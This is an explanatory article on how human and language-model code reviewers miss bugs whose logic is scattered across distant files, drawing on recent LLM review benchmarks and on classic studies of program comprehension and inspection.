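# Blind spots of language models reviewing code whose logic is scattered

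## What scattered logic is and how code is reviewed

In code review, someone other than the author reads a proposed change to a program before it is merged into the program. Large language models now do a growing share of this reading, often on code that another model wrote, and often nobody reads the code after them. *CodeReviewBench* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) examined about 518,000 merged changes that a review bot had commented on. In more than half of them, no human did anything visible after the bot's review.

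Some bugs lie within the changed lines, but others arise because a changed line no longer fits with a line elsewhere in the program. A reviewer can recognise the second kind only by connecting the two lines. Logic is scattered when code that serves one purpose is spread across distant parts of a program, often in several files. The problem is older than language models. Stanley Letovsky and Elliot Soloway named one form of it the "delocalized plan" in 1986.

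### How a change reaches its reviewer

A repository holds a program's files and the history of changes to them. To change the program, a programmer works on a branch, which is a separate line of development, and then opens a pull request. GitHub's *About pull requests* defines a pull request as a proposal to merge code changes from one branch into another. Each pull request has a description, a discussion and a diff, which lists the lines added and removed. Reviewers comment on those lines, the author revises, and someone merges the result.

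*A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices* (Khan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers 104 research papers and describes a step before commenting, which is gathering background on the affected files, related issues and history. This step matters most for scattered logic, but researchers now seldom test it separately. It was a central subject in 16 of the 60 datasets the survey counts from before language models arrived, and a separate task in only one of the 31 since, although some newer tests cover it implicitly.

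Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *CR-Bench-v2*, write the reviewer's task as a mapping:

(PR, S) → R, where PR = {C, Δ, M}

C stands for the individual commits (saved steps) in the pull request, Δ for the diff, M for the title, description and author, and S for the whole codebase before the change. R is the set of review comments, each with a suggested fix. The other half of a scattered piece of logic is usually in S but not in Δ.

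Reviewers built on language models differ in how much of S they can reach. The simplest kind receives a fixed prompt containing the diff and answers once. Whoever builds the prompt can add more context, but has to decide beforehand which other code matters. *SWE-PRBench* (2026) uses three frozen versions of the prompt, ranging from roughly what a GitHub notification email contains to an approximation of what a programmer sees with the repository open in an editor.

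A review agent makes that choice itself. It is a language model that can open files, search and run commands in the repository while it reviews. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) gave such agents a copy of each repository and asked for a ranked list of findings. The agents spent 75% of their turns reading and searching, and 8% running code. An agent can therefore reach any line in the program if something prompts it to look there.

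### One correct function and two distant files

Take a web service with paying customers. A pull request adds one function, and the diff contains nothing else:

```diff
  # accounts/service.py
+ def deactivate_account(account_id):
+     account = Account.get(account_id)
+     account.active = False
+     account.save()
```

Every line is correct. The function loads the account, marks it inactive and saves it. A reader of the diff might ask for a test, or ask what happens if the account does not exist. Those are fair comments and neither touches the bug. Two other files, which the pull request leaves alone, contain this:

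```python
# auth/permissions.py
@cached(seconds=3600)
def permissions_for(account_id):
    account = Account.get(account_id)
    return account.role.permissions if account.active else set()

# billing/monthly.py
def charge_customers():
    for account in Account.where(has_plan=True):
        charge(account, account.plan.price)
```

Suppose the service looks up a user's permissions at 9:55 and an administrator deactivates the account at 10:00. The user can still open and delete things until 10:55, and the service keeps billing them every month. To catch this, a reviewer must find out that the permission lookup caches each result for an hour and that billing charges every account that has a plan. The new function doesn't clear the cache or remove the plan.

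One of the two facts is easier to find than the other. A search for `active` leads to the permissions file, but the line it finds looks reassuring because it returns an empty set for an inactive account. The problem is three lines above it. The same search doesn't lead to the billing file, because the word doesn't occur there. The billing code is missing a check, and to notice that, a reviewer has to ask what else the service does with accounts and read the code that does it.

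This is a non-local bug, one that a reviewer can recognise only with code or knowledge from outside the changed lines. If the author had typed `account.active = True` by mistake, the bug would have been diff-visible, meaning that a reviewer could recognise it from the changed lines alone.

### Kinds of scattered logic

Distant pieces of code can depend on each other in several ways.

| Kind | Example |
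|---|---|
| Contract between caller and called function | `get_price()` starts to return cents, and an unchanged invoice page still reads the number as euros |
| Shared state | One function empties a list while another is still working through it |
| Rule repeated in several places | Three upload forms limit file size, and a change lowers the limit in two of them |
| Setting that changes distant behaviour | A configuration file switches on automatic retries, and a payment function now charges twice |
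| Inherited behaviour | `delete()` in a parent class begins to erase attachments, and so does every class built on it |

The account example combines two of these. The cached permissions are shared state, and the billing code breaks the repeated rule that an inactive account should get nothing and owe nothing.

Real cases are more complicated. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SecPRBench, a benchmark built from 265 security flaws in nine widely used projects. One comes from Wasmtime, which runs WebAssembly programs, where a change broke the contract between a function and its caller. The function now expected a table's number under one numbering scheme, but the unchanged caller still supplied it under another, so the two could refer to different tables. In Firefox, a change added repeated writes to a string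 holding the locale, which background workers might be reading at the same time. In the download tool curl, an application could clear the setting for the "Referer" header and the old value would remain, but only if automatic handling of that header was off.

Rules that must be repeated across a codebase are broken on a large scale. *The History Is the Detector* (Wu, Eykholt and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study that applied 135 security-relevant usage rules to the Linux kernel and flagged 22,568 possible violations. The earlier study's researchers read 400 of these by hand and confirmed 246.

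### Recall, precision and what counts as a hit

Suppose a reviewer goes through ten pull requests, each with one known bug, and files forty findings. Six of the findings each match a different known bug. Recall is the share of known bugs that the reviewer reports, here 6 out of 10, or 60%. Precision is the share of findings that match known bugs, here 6 out of 40, or 15%.

A reviewer that lists every possible problem will score well on recall but waste its readers' time. Recall@k corrects for this by counting only the reviewer's k highest-ranked findings on each pull request. If a reviewer finds six of ten known defects, and the matching finding ranks first in two cases, second to fifth in three, and seventh in one, then recall@1 is 20% and recall@5 is 50%.

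All of these figures depend on what counts as a match. A comment about missing error handling in `deactivate_account` would be on the right lines but miss the flaw. In SecPRBench, Yang and colleagues credited a finding only if it explained the cause of the flaw. In 68% of the misses, the agent had reported a problem in a file containing the flaw but described a different mechanism. Scoring by location would have counted most of those misses as hits.

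### Two yardsticks, both bent

Precision and recall need an answer key, and researchers usually get one in either of two ways.

The older way to judge a generated review is to compare it with what human reviewers wrote about the same change. Early studies compared the wording, which works badly because two comments can describe the same problem in different words. Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SWR-Bench*, found that a standard measure of word overlap agreed with human preferences between reviews less often than chance would. They instead had a language model check whether a generated review covered each problem the human reviewers had raised.

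That repairs the comparison, but the answer key still consists of human comments. These are often unclear or noisy, as *When Single Agent Is Enough* (2026) notes, and most are about something other than bugs. Before Zeng and colleagues filtered their data, less than 15% of the changes reviewers asked for affected what the software does. Reviewers also miss many bugs. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites research by Kononenko and colleagues in which 54% of reviews at Mozilla failed to identify bugs in the commits under review. When a model spots a problem that humans overlooked, there is no human comment for it to match, as *Automating Code Review* (2025) points out. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), 1,189 of 1,290 comments by ChatGPT matched no human comment, and matching cannot show how many of those were noise.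 This matters for scattered logic because, if human reviewers also tend to overlook the billing file, the key omits that bug and a model that finds it gets a lower precision score.

Some findings that don't match the answer key really are wrong, though, because ignoring distant code produces false alarms as well as misses. Zeng and colleagues read 100 findings about functional problems that their key had marked as false, and attributed 48 to a failure to take in the surrounding code. In one, the tool warned that unpacking a variable might crash, but the same commit had built that variable in a form that made unpacking safe.

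The newer method starts from bugs that developers later confirmed and fixed. Researchers find the pull request that last touched the affected lines before the fix, and ask the model to review it as if it were new. Using real bugs is a large improvement, but the list of known bugs is still incomplete. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) had agents search whole repositories and scored their findings against the bugs that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. Precision stayed below 9%, yet human and model judges considered about 85% of the findings valid. By the paper's estimate, even a perfect finder of the bugs that maintainers eventually fix would reach only 26–47% precision.

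Tracing a fix back to the change that introduced the bug is also unreliable, and scattered logic makes it more so. Suppose the maintainers repair the billing bug by adding a check to `charge_customers`. The trace then leads to the change that added the billing code, perhaps years before anyone could deactivate an account, and a model reviewing that older change has no bug to find. For CRBugBench, the benchmark behind the agent figures above, Yang and colleagues had a language model check 1,168 links between fixes and earlier changes, and kept 736. SecPRBench's labels are more reliable because, for most of its flaws, the builders ran the same attack on the code before the change, after it and after the repair, and required the attack to work only on the version between the change and the repair.

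Some benchmarks deliberately exclude non-local bugs. Pereira and colleagues asked a model whether each bug could be inferred from the code change itself and dropped those that needed outside context. They then dropped every bug whose fix traced back to more than one pull request, as a fix that touches several old files would be expected to. After both filters, 584 of 2,294 candidates remained. Each remaining pull request has one labelled bug, and other correct findings do not count towards detection. The best reviewers still found only about a third of the labelled bugs in the subset used for testing, so a low score does not by itself show that scattered logic is the cause.

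Zhang and colleagues propose using whether developers act on a comment as a third key. The data grows daily and requires no experts, but it cannot distinguish a useless comment from a good one that a busy developer put off.

### When a miss is a blind spot

Language models vary from run to run, so one miss is weak evidence of a blind spot. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, had one model read the same defective functions eight times. A single reading caught 10.7% of the defects and all eight together caught 30.0%, but the eight readings also flagged 16.0% of correct functions at least once. Results varied less in *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), a test from the security company Snyk that repeated identical scans five times. Of the 158 known flaws that models found at all, 134 turned up in every run.

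A blind spot is a kind of bug that reviewers miss more often than other kinds, repeatedly and across different models. SecPRBench offers some evidence that such kinds exist. Eight agents reviewed its 265 changes, and all of them missed the same 23 flaws. If the agents had erred independently, each at its own average rate, the expected number would be about 0.05. Part of that gap only means that some flaws are harder to find than others. One reason seems to be that their causes are spread across more files. Averaged over the agents, recall was 69.6% for flaws whose cause lay in one file and 38.5% for flaws whose cause took five or more files to understand, and the decline persisted among diffs of similar size. Yang and colleagues call this comparison observational. Each agent also reviewed each change only once, so the results don't show whether a model misses the same kinds of flaw repeatedly.

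When every model misses a defect, the test may also be at fault. In Dong's study, the first three families of models missed 57 of 110 defects in every reading. Two model raters judged that for 44 of those 57, the specification didn't settle what the function should do, so there was arguably nothing to catch. The account example has the same weakness if the company intends to bill deactivated customers until their contracts end.

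The cleanest test would move the permission lookup and the billing loop into the diff next to `deactivate_account`, leaving the bug in place. It would run the same reviewers several times on both versions and compare how often they report that a deactivated user keeps access and keeps paying.

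## Six programmers and a Fortran database: the 1986 Yale study

The term "delocalized plan" comes from a study of human programmers. In *Delocalized Plans and Program Comprehension* (1986), Letovsky and Soloway described six professional programmers adding a feature to an existing program. The programmers' mistakes were minor, but the two Yale researchers had the sessions on videotape and could follow the reasoning behind each mistake.

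The program was a small personnel database in Fortran 77, with about 300 lines divided into 15 routines. It stored names, addresses and phone numbers, and it already had a DELETE command. The programmers had 90 minutes to add a RESTORE command, which would bring back a record the user had deleted earlier in the same session. Four were expert maintainers with three to 20 years of professional experience, and two were juniors with less than three. Three of the six finished in time.

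They also had good documentation, including an overview, a description of every routine and its variables, a chart of which routines called which, a description of the database file and a sample session. Some of the programmers said it was better than average.

Letovsky and Soloway asked their subjects to think aloud. Subjects had to say what code or documentation they were looking at and why, and an interviewer prompted anyone who fell silent. This method lets researchers see mistakes as they happen, but the analysis is slow, so such studies use few people, who may not be typical. What people say is also hard to count. The researchers acknowledged that interpretation comes down to finding stretches of behaviour that a theory can explain.

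### One plan in several places

Their theory defines a goal as the intention behind some code, and a plan as a technique for achieving it. To add up a list of numbers, for instance, a programmer sets a total to zero, reads a number, adds it to the total and goes back for the next. An experienced reader who sees `Total = Total + New` recognises the whole plan from that one line, because the pattern is familiar and the other lines are right beside it. In this theory, understanding a program means working back from its lines to the plans, and from the plans to the goals.

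Programmers interleave, nest and merge plans, so the lines of one plan can end up in several routines. Such a plan is called delocalized. Letovsky and Soloway's central claim is that readers are less likely to recognise a delocalized plan correctly than one whose lines are together.

If one line sets `IREC = 0` and another, much further on, prints "Record not found" if `IREC` is zero, their purpose is obvious when they are seen together. A reader who sees only the first line could wait to judge its purpose until the second turns up, or go looking for it. The researchers found that programmers avoid both and instead guess the purpose from what is close at hand, such as the neighbouring lines, the variable's name or the documentation. The guess is often right, but a wrong guess can carry over into the code they write next.

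### A counter that should have gone down

One subject wrote RESTORE by copying and adapting DELETE, as programmers in the study often did with closely related routines. In DELETE he came to a line he didn't understand, which added 1 to a variable called `NCHNGE`. He looked it up and learned that `NCHNGE` held the number of changes made to the database during the session. "Is restoring a record a change? I guess so," he said, and kept the line.

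The line that would have corrected him was in the main routine, which he wasn't looking at:

```fortran
C     in DELETE, and now also in RESTORE
      NCHNGE = NCHNGE + 1

C     in the main routine, at the end of the session
      IF (NCHNGE .NE. 0) CALL PUTDB(...)
```

`PUTDB` writes the database back to its file. The program counts changes only to determine whether anything needs saving. If a user deletes one record and then restores it, the database is back to its original state and doesn't need saving. But in the subject's version, RESTORE adds 1 to the counter, taking it from 1 to 2, so the program writes the unchanged database to the file. If RESTORE subtracted 1, the counter would return to 0 and the program would skip the write.

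Letovsky and Soloway were confident that he would have got this right if he had seen the line in the main routine. That is plausible, but nobody tested it by showing him the line. He could have found it in a program of 300 lines, but he didn't look because he already had an answer. An ordinary test wouldn't have exposed the mistake either, since the deleted record does come back and the only symptom is an unnecessary write.

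### A zero that blocks a shortcut

The second example also comes from DELETE, which doesn't physically remove a record. It does this instead:

```fortran
      STATUS(IREC) = "deleted"
      IREC = 0
```

The first line marks the record so that other routines will ignore it. The second sets `IREC`, which holds the position of the current record, to zero. The reason is less obvious because it is in the search code. When a user gives two commands in a row about the same person, the program skips the search and reuses the position from the first command. Setting `IREC` to zero prevents this shortcut from leading back to a deleted record, which no command should touch.

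Once the program has a RESTORE command, the shortcut becomes useful again. Someone who deletes the wrong record may well restore it in the next command, and the program could go straight to it.

Four of the six subjects reacted visibly to the zero. One was very confused by it and traced the variable forward through the program until he found out what the line did. A more experienced subject explained it immediately. The documentation described `IREC` as the position of the current record, or 0 if no such record existed. He reasoned that the record was being deleted, so the variable should show that there wasn't one. His explanation fitted everything in front of him but was wrong, so his version of the program searches the database needlessly whenever a RESTORE directly follows a DELETE of the same record.

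Two people are too few to support general conclusions about experience. But the confused reader found the right answer because he had no plausible wrong one to accept.

### Two pieces of code that did nothing

In two other examples, the readers understood each piece of code but didn't notice it was redundant. The search shortcut saved the old name and position in two extra variables, then copied the position back into `IREC`, where it already was. None of the programmers who studied the program in detail noticed. Without the duplication, the shortcut needs three fewer lines and two fewer variables.

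The other case concerned the size of the database. CREATE did not add a record if the database was full, and the routine that loaded the file at the start of a session checked that the file wasn't too big. Since CREATE kept the database within the limit, the second check could never fail. Neither the program's original author nor any of its readers noticed this. A cautious programmer might deliberately keep the check in case another program writes to the file, but nobody here had made that choice.

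Letovsky and Soloway thought such leftovers accumulate because readers assume that every piece of code does something essential. Maintainers who understand only part of a program add code and rarely dare to remove any, so the program grows and becomes harder to understand with each change.

### The locally plausible guess

In the first two examples, the subject came up with an explanation before he saw the evidence. *Program Comprehension During Software Maintenance and Evolution* (von Mayrhauser and Vans, 1995) summarises Letovsky's classification of such guesses. A "why" conjecture is about the purpose of some code, a "how" conjecture is about how a program achieves a goal, and a "what" conjecture is about what kind of thing something is. People's confidence in their conjectures ranges from mild suspicion to near certainty. The experienced reader's explanation of the zero was a "why" conjecture,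 and he seems to have had no doubts about it. The subject who wondered whether restoring was a change was openly unsure but moved on anyway.

Letovsky and Soloway believed that programmers are most likely to accept an assumption without checking it when checking looks like a lot of work, the assumption is very plausible and little seems to depend on it. The programmer's assumption about the counter met at least the last two conditions, which may explain why he didn't check it. The same reasoning would also explain why a reviewer of `deactivate_account` stops at the reassuring line in the permissions file.

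The study makes this mechanism plausible but doesn't measure how often it operates. No subject worked on a version of the program with the same lines together, so the claim that distance makes recognition less likely rests on an interpretation of four examples. The zero in DELETE may simply have been an obscure way to block a shortcut, and it might have puzzled people even with the search code on the same page.

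### Why good documentation did not help

Both subjects had looked up the variable that troubled them and found an accurate description. Letovsky and Soloway explained the failure by distinguishing a variable's role, which is what it holds, from its goal, which is the reason for keeping it. The entry for `NCHNGE` gave only the role. They proposed adding the goal, which is to decide at the end of a session whether the file needs updating. A programmer who knows this goal can see that restoring a record cancels a change instead of adding one.

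This remedy does not help with `IREC`, because readers can already guess that its goal is to give access to the current record. Letovsky and Soloway called an update "normal" if it keeps a variable's value in line with its role. Every update to `NCHNGE` was normal, but DELETE set `IREC` to zero to influence the next command's search. For exceptions like this, they prescribed a comment at the assignment, here explaining that the zero stops the search routine from reusing the record.

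To expose redundant code, they suggested documenting each plan separately, with its purpose, its steps and every place in the program that carries it out. An entry for keeping the database within its size limit would list the two places where the number of records can grow. A similar entry for the account service would list the permission lookup and the monthly billing, so whoever added `deactivate_account` would know about both files. But somebody has to write these entries and keep them up to date, and the researchers concluded that a fully satisfactory method would have to wait for automated tools.

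Letovsky and Soloway were less sympathetic to a stricter solution. Some advocates of structured programming wanted maintainers to assume nothing and to read each program alongside a proof that it was correct. Letovsky and Soloway objected that a proof would show that `IREC` is now zero, which is obvious, but not why anyone wanted it to be. They also doubted that people could stop making plausible assumptions, since people rely on such assumptions to understand ordinary language and stories.

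They thought programs that trace where a value goes would be more useful. Such a tool could have connected the counter in DELETE with the test in the main routine. Its benefit would depend on how easy it was to use, because a programmer faced with reams of printed analysis might prefer to risk an occasional wrong guess.

Letovsky and Soloway planned to test whether their documentation led to better maintenance. In 1988, with Pinto, Littman and Lampert, they argued in *Designing Documentation to Compensate for Delocalized Plans* that documentation can make up for a plan being scattered.

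### Reading everything or reading as needed

A companion study from the same group examined how much of a program people read before they change it. It is usually cited as Littman and colleagues (1986), and a journal version, *Mental models and software maintenance*, followed as Letovsky, Pinto and colleagues (1987). The researchers again videotaped experienced programmers extending a personnel database and observed two strategies. Systematic readers traced data through the program to understand how it worked as a whole. As-needed readers studied only the parts they expected to change.

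The systematic readers made successful changes and the as-needed readers failed. According to Letovsky and colleagues, the as-needed readers hadn't learned how the program's parts affected one another, so they missed interactions between them. In *An exploratory study of program comprehension strategies of procedural and object-oriented programmers*, Corritore and Wiedenbeck (2001) connect this with the other Yale study by pointing out that such interactions often arise from delocalized plans.

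The split is strikingly clean, but the programmers chose their own strategies, and the better programmers may simply have been more inclined to read everything. The program was also tiny. Corritore and Wiedenbeck put it at about 200 lines, which a person can read in full in a morning, while few real programs are short enough for that.

*Expert Problem Solving Strategies for Program Comprehension* (Koenemann and Robertson, 1991) used a program about three times as long, a 636-line text formatter in Pascal. None of the 12 experienced programmers read it systematically. On average, they looked at a fifth of its procedures and functions and never came across any mention of another 24%. One subject guessed that a routine must exist and added, "I'm not sure where it's called from? And I don't really care?" Another predicted the contents of one routine from reading its counterpart, because "you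 like to believe other programmers are rational."

Reading as needed worked fairly well for these programmers, although they failed to notice some delocalized interactions. Koenemann and Robertson thought that most of these would have become obvious if the subjects had been able to run their modified programs. Running a program can expose interactions that make it visibly fail, but is less likely to expose a needless write like the one in the Yale study, or a problem with a bill that goes out a month after the change.

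In a later experiment, reported in *Comprehension strategies and difficulties in maintaining object-oriented systems*, Karahasanović, Levine and Thomas had 38 computer science students modify a library system written in 3,600 lines of Java. The first task was to remove the ISBN book number, which was used in places scattered through the code. Sixteen of the 22 systematic readers got both tasks right, compared with eight of the 16 as-needed readers, and the two groups took about the same time overall. With groups this small, the difference could be due to chance. The researchers also defined "systematic" more loosely than the Yale group did, counting anyone who tried to get an overview before making changes.

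One as-needed reader in that experiment deleted the definition of the ISBN field and followed the resulting error messages to most of the code that still used it. The student found the rest by going through the program's dialogues one at a time. An error message can point to a distant line that refers to something missing, but not to a missing check like the one in the billing loop.

In larger programs, the choice of what to read next matters more than the total amount read. Robillard, Coelho and Murphy, in *How Effective Developers Investigate Source Code* (2004), gave five developers the same change to make in a text editor of about 65,000 lines. The researchers' own solution took about 65 lines in six files. Nobody could read the whole program, but the successful developers were still methodical. They learned enough about its structure to write a detailed plan, and they searched by following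 connections in the code, such as from a function to its callers. The unsuccessful ones skimmed and guessed. The researchers saw signs of "inattention blindness", the failure to notice something in plain view, in developers who skimmed. Being methodical didn't take extra time, as the successful developers needed only about half the time they had. With five participants, this study too is a close description of a few people at work, and the researchers offered it as a source of hypotheses.

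In all these studies the programmers were changing code, so their wrong guesses ended up in their own code. A reviewer starts from someone else's guess, and later experiments on code inspectors examined that situation directly. If the subject's RESTORE command arrived as a pull request, the diff would contain the line that adds 1 to `NCHNGE`. A careful reviewer might compare it with DELETE, find the identical line there and take that as confirmation that the line is correct.

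## Inspecting object-oriented code: the Strathclyde experiments

Around 2000, researchers at the University of Strathclyde in Glasgow ran three experiments in which students searched for mistakes in code they had not written. *Object-oriented inspection in the face of delocalisation* (Dunsmore, Roper and Wood, 2000) reports the first, and *Investigating Effective Inspection of Object-Oriented Code* (Dunsmore, 2002) describes all three in full.

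The experiments studied inspection, an older and more formal kind of code review in which people look for defects without running the code. The subjects were third-year computer science students who had just spent several weeks programming a small system in Java. Working alone under exam conditions, each student then inspected about 200 lines of code that extended such a system. The researchers had planted most of the defects, but a few were accidental.

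### The defects that half the class missed

In the first experiment, 41 students had up to two hours to inspect an extension to a library system that let users reserve videos. They could read the code however they liked. A group of 18 and a group of 23 received the same code with different sets of ten defects. On average, they found 6.3 and 6.7 of the ten, respectively.

Nine of these 20 defects were non-local, meaning a reader needed information from outside the 200 lines to understand them. On average, 51% of the students found each non-local defect, compared with 76% for the other eleven. Eight defects were each found by half or fewer of the students in a group, and six of those eight were non-local.

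One was in a method that should delete reservations once their date has passed. Slightly shortened, it reads:

```java
if (today.after(reservations.elementAt(i)))
    reservations.removeElementAt(i);
```

The code compares today's date with a whole reservation instead of the reservation's date. Java accepts this because `after` takes any object. A reservation isn't a date, so the comparison is always false and old reservations stay on the list. Half the group found the defect. To recognise it, a reader has to know facts from three different classes: what `elementAt` returns, what `after` expects and that reservations have a `getDate` method.

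Distance didn't always hide a defect. Almost everyone found two of the nine non-local defects, both of which contradicted the class diagram and what the students already knew about libraries. Nobody in either group noticed that a loop deleted items from a list while stepping through it. The defects differed in kind as well as in distance, so distance may not account for the whole 25-percentage-point gap.

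Reading order seemed to matter too. Most students appeared to read from top to bottom. One line called a method several lines too early, but a reader could notice this only after learning what the method did from code further down the page. A third of the group found the mistake, mostly late in the session.

Dunsmore also asked 13 professionals which kinds of defect caused them the most problems. Twelve chose defects whose information is spread over several classes, and none chose defects identifiable from a single method. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that the difficulty wasn't limited to students.

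### Why classes and small methods scatter logic

An object-oriented program is divided into classes, which combine data with the functions that work on it. Programmers call these functions methods and try to keep them short, so a single task often passes through a chain of them. A class can also inherit methods from a parent class and replace some of them with its own. The version that runs may depend on the object the program is handling at that moment.

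In `deactivate_account`, for instance, the single call `account.save()` can hide several steps. `Account` might inherit `save` from a parent class, `save` might call a method named `validate`, and business accounts might have their own `validate` that refuses to save an inactive account. The four-line function would then depend on three classes, only one of which appears in its code.

Dunsmore thought that following all such links could easily turn a 200-line inspection into one ten times as long. Older kinds of program also scatter logic, as the Fortran database at Yale did. No group in these experiments inspected a version of the program written without classes, so the claim that classes make the problem worse rests on argument and earlier research into software maintenance.

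### Reading in order and writing summaries

Dunsmore and colleagues concluded that inspectors needed help with what to read, how to read it and how to understand the code they don't read. They called the last "localising the delocalisation". Deciding what to read is difficult because any way of dividing a program separates pieces that depend on each other. The later experiments largely set that problem aside and focused on reading order and on supplying information from distant code.

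Their first remedy was a systematic technique in which the inspector starts with the classes and methods that depend least on others and writes a short summary of what each method does. If a method relies on code elsewhere, the inspector reads that code too, following the links until they can write the summary with confidence. Anyone who later finds a call to that method can read the summary instead of the code.

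Dunsmore illustrates this with a method that should report whether an email address belongs to a registered user. It starts with the answer "false" and, on finding a match, sets the answer to "false" again. This error is easy to overlook in the code but hard to miss in an accurate summary, such as "returns false whether or not the address matches a user".

The second experiment compared this technique with unguided reading. The results cover 53 students, who had 90 minutes to inspect each of two extensions to a hotel booking system, one for a gym and one for conference rooms. Every student read one extension without guidance and, two weeks later, the other with the systematic technique. Each extension had ten planted defects, half of them delocalized, and the students found three more in the gym code.

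The systematic technique made little difference to how many defects readers found. In the gym code, unguided readers found 3.4 of 13 defects on average and systematic readers found 3.9. In the conference-room code, they found 3.0 and 3.4 of 10. Both differences could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.51 and 0.37).

Every unguided reader missed the same three delocalized defects, while 12%, 18% and 32% of the systematic readers found them. But all the students used the systematic technique second, so practice may have helped them.

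The fixed reading order also made one mistake harder to catch. A line in the conference-room code passed values to a method in the wrong order, and 75% of the unguided readers noticed, compared with 32% of the systematic readers. To catch it, the systematic readers had to look back at a method they had already read and summarised, but the technique kept them moving forward through the code.

### A checklist, summaries and use cases compared

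For the third experiment, the researchers refined the systematic technique and added two others. One was a checklist of 18 questions, such as whether a method uses all its parameters and whether the code calls the correct method on the correct object. Dunsmore derived the questions from the defects in the first two experiments.

The other new technique starts from use cases, which describe what someone does with the system, such as cancelling a flight booking. The inspector turns each use case into scenarios: the cancellation succeeds, no such booking exists, or the plane has already left. For each scenario, the inspector writes down the expected result, follows a diagram of the calls between objects, and checks the code it leads to.

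The 69 students, 23 for each technique, had 90 minutes to inspect an extension to an airline booking system. It contained 14 planted defects, eight of them delocalized.

| Average per student | Checklist | Systematic summaries | Use cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| All defects found | 7.3 of 14 (52%) | 6.2 of 14 (44%) | 5.7 of 14 (41%) |
| Delocalized defects found | 3.6 of 8 (45%) | 3.7 of 8 (46%) | 3.0 of 8 (38%) |
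| Local defects found | 3.7 of 6 (62%) | 2.5 of 6 (42%) | 2.7 of 6 (46%) |
| False alarms | 3.4 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| Minutes taken | 72 | 77 | 82 |

The checklist group found on average 1.1 more defects than the summary group and 1.6 more than the use-case group. The differences between the three techniques were not significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.088). The checklist also had a built-in advantage, because 11 of the 14 defects resembled those that Dunsmore had used to write its questions. One defect was an unused method parameter, which a checklist question covered directly. In the checklist group, 83% spotted it, compared with about a quarter of each of the other groups.

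The checklist's lead over the summaries came entirely from local defects. Dunsmore, Roper and Wood (2003), in *Practical Code Inspection Techniques for Object-Oriented Systems*, concluded that the summaries seemed to deal better with delocalization, but the evidence for this is thin. Of the eight delocalized defects, five were each found by more than 60% of the students writing summaries, while only three were found by that share of the students using the checklist. But one of the other three defects was missed by all the students writing summaries, and the two groups' averages across the eight are almost equal.

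That sixth defect was a missing method call, much like the missing check in the billing loop. A summary describes what a method does, so it doesn't reveal that a call is missing. The defect was found by 30% of the use-case group, who had a diagram showing the missing call, and by 26% of the checklist group, who had questions about whether each method matched its specification. The students writing summaries should have made the same comparison, but Dunsmore suspected that the technique didn't do enough to make them.

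Dunsmore recommended that teams combine at least two techniques. Gonçalves, Fregnan and colleagues tested checklist guidance again in *Do explicit review strategies improve code review performance?* (2022). The Swiss research magazine Horizons reported from the University of Zurich that checklists can make the search for errors more efficient.

### Both halves on the same page

The Strathclyde students often had to look up distant information as well as connect it. A later experiment removed most of the looking up. Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli (2019), in *Associating working memory capacity and code change ordering with code review performance*, had 50 developers, nearly all professionals, review one small and two large changes to a text editor. They worked in a browser, with the old and new code side by side, and took a median of 84 minutes in total. The changes contained 22 defects. Six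 were delocalized, meaning that reviewers had to combine several parts of the code to find them, or could find them much more easily that way. Reviewers couldn't open other files, but the diff and the methods around it contained all the necessary information.

One of the six was in the small change, which let users rearrange columns:

```java
// VFSDirectoryEntryTableModel.java
void columnMoved(int from, int to)

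// VFSDirectoryEntryTable.java
columnMoved(e.getToIndex(), e.getFromIndex());
```

The method expects the old position first and the new one second, but the call passes them in reverse order. In the small change, which showed 31 lines of new code, 38 of the 50 reviewers (76%) found the mistake. One of the large changes showed 490 lines and contained two swaps of the same kind. Among the 25 people who reviewed it as their first large change, 36% found one swap and 32% found the other. The small review always came first, so tiredness could have contributed to the lower rates, but people who reviewed the same large change last did about equally well.

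Dunsmore didn't class such a swap as delocalized, but Baum and colleagues did. Whether a defect counts as delocalized is partly a matter of judgement, which is one reason not to compare rates across the studies too closely.

Baum and colleagues suspected that reviewers were limited by their working memory, which can hold only a few items for a short time while a person uses them. To measure it, they asked 45 of the reviewers to remember letters while doing arithmetic. Reviewers with higher scores found more delocalized defects, with a rank correlation of 0.24. Ignoring ties, this means the higher scorer found more of these defects in about 62% of pairs of reviewers. For local defects the correlation was practically zero (−0.01).

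This fits the theory, but the effect is modest. Finding delocalized defects correlated more strongly with the time a reviewer spent (0.44) and with regular practice in reviewing (0.31). If large changes overload working memory, people with low scores should also lose more when they move from a small change to a large one. Baum and colleagues looked for that pattern and found no reliable sign of it. They also couldn't rule out that reviewers put less effort into long changes.

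They also tested whether showing related parts of a change together helps. This could matter because reviewers tend to follow the order on the screen. According to Bacchelli (2022), reviewers in an earlier study started with the first file shown in more than half of the reviews, and almost 40% of their moves were to the next file in the list.

In the most realistic comparison, 18 people reviewed one change with related parts close together and another with related parts far apart. Both orders kept the code from each file in one block. The median was 8.7 defects an hour when related parts were close together and 5.5 when they were far apart. The difference in means was 0.43 standard deviations, usually considered a small effect, and could be due to chance (p = 0.11). Across all 50 participants and all the orders tested, the difference was only 0.13 standard deviations. The researchers had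 calculated that they needed at least 60 participants, so the question remains open.

### What human misses say about a model's misses

Like the review agents in SecPRBench, the students in the first Strathclyde experiment found fewer defects when the relevant information was spread out. The two studies differ in their code, defects and definitions, so we can't tell from them whether people or agents have more trouble with scattered logic. Yang, He and colleagues have since used a regression to test whether scattered bugs are harder for review agents, but a result about agents alone can't settle the comparison with people either.

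If a model misses the billing loop, that doesn't by itself show a weakness that people don't share. To show that, researchers would have to give people and models the same changes and find that the models' performance drops more as the relevant lines get farther apart. They would also have to give both enough time, because time was strongly associated with success among the human reviewers.

People and models may miss the same bugs for different reasons. A person comparing line 40 with line 400 has to remember one of them or scroll back. A language model with both lines in its prompt can draw on either whenever it produces the next word, though it may still use a long prompt badly. If it misses the swapped column positions when both files are in the prompt, limited working memory in the human sense is a poor explanation. When the relevant code is outside the prompt, the result depends first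 on whether the agent opens the right file.

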